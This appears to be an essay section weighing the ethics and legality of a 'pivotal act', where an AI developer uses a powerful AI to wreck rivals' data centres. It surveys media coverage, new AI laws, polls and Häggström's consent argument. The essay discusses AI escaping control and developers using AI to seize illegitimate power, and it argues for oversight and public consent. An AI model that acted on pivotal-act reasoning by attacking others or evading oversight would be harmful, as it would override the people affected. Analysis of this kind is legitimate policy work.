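Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) covered MIRI's decision to stop publishing most of its work, calling it the most extreme reaction yet to worries about dangerous research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the decision was useful because others could learn from its consequences. The article treats the decision as a question of scientific openness. It mentions MIRI's fear of an unchecked superintelligence, but not the outline MIRI had published a year earlier.

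Yudkowsky's article for *TIME* in March 2023 got far more attention. It appeared a week after the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Yudkowsky argued that six months was not nearly enough. The day after it came out, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about his prediction that everyone on Earth would die. People in the room laughed, and she answered that the government was working on a coordinated approach to the risks of AI.

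Much of the criticism of Yudkowsky's article concerned airstrikes on data centres. He had also written that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes or private violence, and Yudkowsky replied that he meant states enforcing an international agreement. This distinction matters because a treaty that governments have debated and signed is much closer to consent than a company's secret operation. But he had disclosed the force his plan might require, and people found this the hardest part to accept. Other people who favour drastic measures may have concluded that it's safer not to mention them.

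By September 2026 politicians were taking superintelligence seriously, but they left most of the checking to the companies. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A few days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, 2026).

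An outside auditor might notice that a company was planning to disable its rivals, but only if told to look for such plans. The accord is voluntary, so a company that had decided to break the law could withdraw from it. Its signatories are also all American, but a pivotal act would affect every country.

### Do AI laws cover a developer that seizes power?

Attacking other people's computers is already a crime almost everywhere. But criminal law mostly works by punishing people afterwards, which is little use against a company that has become too powerful to prosecute. An effective law would need to reveal the danger earlier, and the new AI laws do this mainly for accidents and misuse by customers.

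California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

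Suppose a company's executives closely supervised their AI while it wrecked every competitor's data centre. The damage would far exceed $1 billion, but the AI would have remained under human control and oversight throughout. On a plain reading, the definition does not cover this attack, though it would if the executives had not been paying attention.

Other parts of the law could still help. Large developers must send summaries to the state of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. This matters because a pivotal act would start with a model that the public couldn't use. The law also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same approach.

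The European Union's AI Act is worded more broadly, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to society as a whole. But the code of practice for complying with the act names only four risks that companies must always examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It lists concentration of power only among further examples that companies might consider. The act also exempts systems that serve exclusively military or national-security purposes, so it would not restrain a government's own project. And since the act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, an American company that kept its strongest model to itself might have no obligations under it.

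Legislators could close part of this gap fairly easily by also requiring companies to assess and report the risk that they themselves will use AI to gain illegitimate power. A founder who wanted such power would lie in the report, but many employees would have to help prepare it, and any of them could then expose a specific false statement.

### What polls have asked

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults. Of those polled, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation, and 73% wanted robust regulation of advanced AI.

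The institute campaigns for such restrictions, and few people would object to waiting until a dangerous technology is "proven safe". Gallup, which does not campaign for them, found similar caution in spring 2025, when 80% of the Americans it surveyed wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

These polls ask about superintelligence or regulation, not pivotal acts, and both sides of the dispute could cite the 64% figure. A defender might argue that a pivotal act would stop the reckless development that most people oppose. But to carry one out, a developer would first have to build an extremely powerful AI, probably long before anyone had proved it safe, and most people oppose that too.

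Pollsters asking about pivotal acts would have to tell people who would act, how much force they would use, who would be in charge afterwards, and how likely extinction would be without the act. The answers would probably depend heavily on the risk of extinction, and experts' estimates of it differ by tens of percentage points. Pollsters would also need respondents from more than one country, since Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population.

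### The argument from consent

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close family members. Any sensible passenger would refuse, but the driver at least asks for consent. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, points out that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI's models might endanger.

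A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström does not think this calculation settles the matter, because multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses can lead to absurd conclusions. He thinks the present risk is far higher, well into double-digit percentages. He also warns that risks accumulate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction for the sake of advanced AI. If each new model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. A group that had to destroy its rivals' chips again every few years would similarly add risk with each attack, and people's consent to the first attack would not cover later ones.

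Consent is hard to define for a decision that affects everyone. In medicine, each patient can refuse a treatment. If everyone on Earth could veto a project and one person in a million objected, any of 8,000 people could stop it, so almost no large project could go ahead. But if a majority decides, some people bear the risk without having agreed to it. Häggström concludes that individual informed consent is the wrong standard for decisions of this size. He asks instead for democratically legitimate collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and says that at present there is "none of this".

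His paper is about companies that build and release AI, but the argument applies to a pivotal act at least as strongly. People would need to consent to the chance that the act kills them, to the use of force against those who refuse to stop, and to whoever holds power afterwards. Someone could reasonably accept the danger and the force but refuse to be ruled by the people who used it.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp give another reason for involving the public in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that research on existential risk has relied heavily on what they call a techno-utopian approach, which values a vast and technologically advanced future far more than most people do. They object to letting a small group with unusual values decide which risks everyone should take. If a few researchers or executives decided on a pivotal act, they would be making such value judgments for everyone,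 including the choice of *k*.

### Emergency, secrecy and the other developers

Defenders can reply that an emergency leaves no time to ask for consent, just as a surgeon doesn't wait for an unconscious patient to sign a form. But the surgeon can assume that the patient wants to live, does only what the injury requires, and has to answer to a hospital and the courts afterwards. A group attempting a pivotal act could assume that people want to live, but not that they agree about the danger. The same act would look like a rescue to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 90% and an unprovoked attack to someone who puts it at 2%.

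The emergency would also not be a surprise, since Yudkowsky and others have been describing it for years. Governments could decide in advance who may declare such an emergency, what evidence they need, and when their special powers end. If a rival were three weeks from finishing a lethal AGI, there would be no time for a worldwide vote, but the group could still follow rules that people had already approved. Such rules can fail, as Germany's did in 1933, but without them the group would have to invent its own limits while rushing to act.

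The Manhattan Project shows how an emergency measure can outlast its original reason. The project began mainly out of fear of a German bomb, but it tested its own bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Its physicists had considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely, but the report that Häggström cites recommended further work, and the project carried out the test without asking the public.

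Another reply is that a group can't ask permission without giving away its plan. A company that announced how it would disable Chinese data centres would help China defend them, and might provoke an attack on its own data centres. This is a good reason to keep technical details secret. But nuclear powers keep their targets and launch codes secret while telling citizens who can order a launch. An AGI project could publish who had authority over its AI, what it would never do, and when its powers would end, and let a committee of legislators see the rest in private. Even this might alarm other countries, but if the project published nothing, their spies could well discover the plan anyway, and those countries would have no published limits to reassure them.

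The most persuasive reply is that the developers racing to build AGI don't have public consent either. If developers with ethical objections refuse to carry out a pivotal act but the race continues, the least scrupulous developer wins. People also don't usually need someone's permission to stop that person from endangering others. If Häggström's driver sped towards the open bridge without asking the passengers, one of them could justifiably grab the wheel.

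This justifies using force against the reckless driver, but grabbing the wheel might also crash the car, and the other passengers have not agreed to that risk. A company with an AGI ready for a pivotal act is also more like the driver of another taxi heading for the same bridge than like a passenger, because it got its AGI by taking part in the race. This second driver proposes to ram the first taxi. The passengers in both cars would probably rather have the police block the road, if the police could get there in time.
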